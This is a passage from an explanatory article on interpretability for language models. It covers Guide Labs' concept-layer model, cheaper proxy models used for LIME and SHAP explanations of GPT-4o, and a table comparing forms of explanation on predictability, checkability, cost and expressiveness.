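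Guide Labs, where Madsen later worked on the problem, adds concepts during training instead. Its model Steerling-8B has a layer of concepts just before the output. For each possible output token y, the logit is

logit(y) = Σ φ_c(y) + ρ(y)

where φ_c(y) is the contribution of concept c and ρ(y) is the part that no concept explains. Suppose "sleep" contributes 2.0, "music" contributes 0.5 and the unexplained part is 1.0 (invented numbers), for a total of 3.5. Removing "sleep" from this layer lowers the logit by exactly 2.0, so the explanation agrees perfectly with the model for this kind of edit.

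The concept's name can still mislead readers. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a variable labelled "sports" that also carries hidden information about gender. Its score correctly predicts the effect of removing it, but readers would misunderstand why removing it has that effect. They therefore also require that the concepts be described accurately and explain at least a minimum share of the output.

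Building such a model takes a lot of preparation. Guide Labs created a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens. It reports that its model, Steerling-8B, came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Guide Labs did this evaluation itself, but the result weakens the objection that models designed for interpretability can't compete.

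Such models are still only partly interpretable, because the sum is exact only at the last step, after an ordinary network has computed how strongly to activate each concept. If "plays" and "asleep" activate a concept only when they occur together, the concept's score doesn't show that. Guide Labs acknowledges that its definition of interpretability doesn't cover every part of the network.

### Explaining a large model through a cheaper one

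Cost is a problem even for simple highlights. A LIME explanation with 1,000 samples needs 1,000 runs of the model, so explaining 50 prompts takes 50,000. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Revitalizing Black-Box Interpretability*, estimate that this would cost more than $100 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They propose explaining a cheaper model, called a proxy, and using the result for the expensive one:

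1. For each task, they test whether the proxy's explanations are at least 90% as accurate as the expensive model's own. The test uses up to 50 inputs and a confidence level of 95%.
2. For each new input, they check that both models give the same answer.
3. If they do, the proxy's explanation applies to both. Otherwise, they explain the expensive model directly.

Liu and colleagues tested LIME and SHAP on 12 models. For GPT-4o, they report an average saving of 90.5% across three datasets, counting proxies that run on the user's own computer as free. If the user pays for access to the proxies, the results imply an average saving of about 87%, and about 79% on exam questions.

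Fidelity here is the percentage of altered inputs for which an explanation correctly predicts GPT-4o's output. The table shows the fidelity of LIME explanations from GPT-4o itself and from two Qwen 2.5 models.

| Dataset | From GPT-4o | From Qwen 2.5 7B | From Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentences (SST) | 91.7 | 89.6 | 86.4 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 88.0 | 80.8 | 82.2 |
| Short-answer questions (Natural Questions) | 97.7 | 89.4 | 91.5 |

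A method that always predicted the original output could also score well if the alterations rarely changed that output, so a practical task is a better test. Liu and colleagues used SHAP scores to remove unimportant examples from GPT-4o's prompts while keeping at least 90% of its performance. Averaged over eight tasks, they could remove 55% of the examples using proxy explanations, 60% using GPT-4o's own explanations, and 46% by deleting at random. They describe the proxies as reaching 91.3% of the performance of GPT-4o's explanations, but the proxies improved on random deletion by only about two-thirds as much.

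This may be a good trade-off for someone shortening prompts. It is less suited to finding out how GPT-4o works, because two models can reach the same answers by different steps. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar wanted faithfulness tests to examine the deployed model itself for a similar reason. Liu and colleagues also warn that small and large models may agree less on complex reasoning. A cheaper LIME explanation is still a list of single scores, so it is no more expressive.

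### One neutral pair in five forms

Suppose a model correctly labels the guitarist pair neutral because it detects no information about the man's job in the premise. The five forms of explanation could represent different parts of this decision.

| Form | What it could show | What it would omit |
|---|---|---|
| Token scores | "Professional" mattered | The premise doesn't mention his job |
| Token pairs | "Professional" and "stage" interacted | Being on a stage suggests the claim without proving it |
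| Contrast | "Professional" favoured "neutral" over "entailment" | What the premise would need to contain for entailment |
| Written rationale | The premise doesn't mention his job, and amateurs play on stages too | Evidence that the model used this reason |
| Internal graph | A feature for an unsupported claim raised the score for "neutral" | Why attention found no supporting statement |

Only the rationale and the graph can represent the missing information. A researcher could combine them by treating the rationale as a hypothesis, turning it into the variables S and C, and testing it by copying internal states between runs. This takes time and requires access to the model's internals. A user without that access can only edit the premise, which may show that the label depends on the missing information but not how the model uses it.

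### The forms compared

No form of explanation has met all four conditions so far. The evidence comes from different models and tasks, so the entries in the table are not a ranking.

| Form | Helps people predict the model | Repeatable and checkable | Affordable | Tells behaviours apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token scores | Little evidence for text: LIME raised accuracy by 1 point, which could be chance (Hase and Bansal) | Partly: deletion can test them, but different methods give different scores | Yes for many uses: proxies cut the cost for GPT-4o by about 87% (Liu and colleagues) | Poorly: AND and OR can have identical Shapley values |
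| Pairs and groups | Unclear: span pairs helped a second model predict labels, but this was not a test on people (Sun and colleagues) | Yes for masked text: SPEX explained 57% to 93% of the variation in outputs | Less so: SPEX needs tens of thousands of runs, and ProxySPEX about a tenth as many | Better: they separate AND from OR but don't name the relation |
| Contrastive highlights | Slightly: 1.5 points better than ordinary highlights (Yin and Neubig) | Partly: they usually found the deciding word in grammar tests, which assume the model used it | Yes: with deletion, the same runs give the scores for both outputs | Partly: they separate reasons for different alternatives but not AND from OR |
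| Written rationales | Unclear: people prefer them, but they also made people accept more wrong advice (*AI Knows Best?*) | Poorly: GPT-2 scored 0% or 100% depending on the test (Parcalabescu and Frank) | Yes to write, but thorough checks cost more | Yes in principle: text can describe relations and missing facts |
| Internal graphs | Unclear: experts gained satisfying insight from about a quarter of prompts | Partly: swapping Texas for California confirmed one step, but people group the features by hand | No for routine use: one graph can take hours to understand | Yes for some steps: they can show "Texas" but not why attention moved there |
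| Concept scores | Unclear: names are readable but can be incomplete | Yes for edits to the concept layer, where the sum is exact (Madsen and colleagues) | Only with special training: Guide Labs labelled over a trillion tokens | Partly: they name ideas absent from the text but not how the network combined the words |
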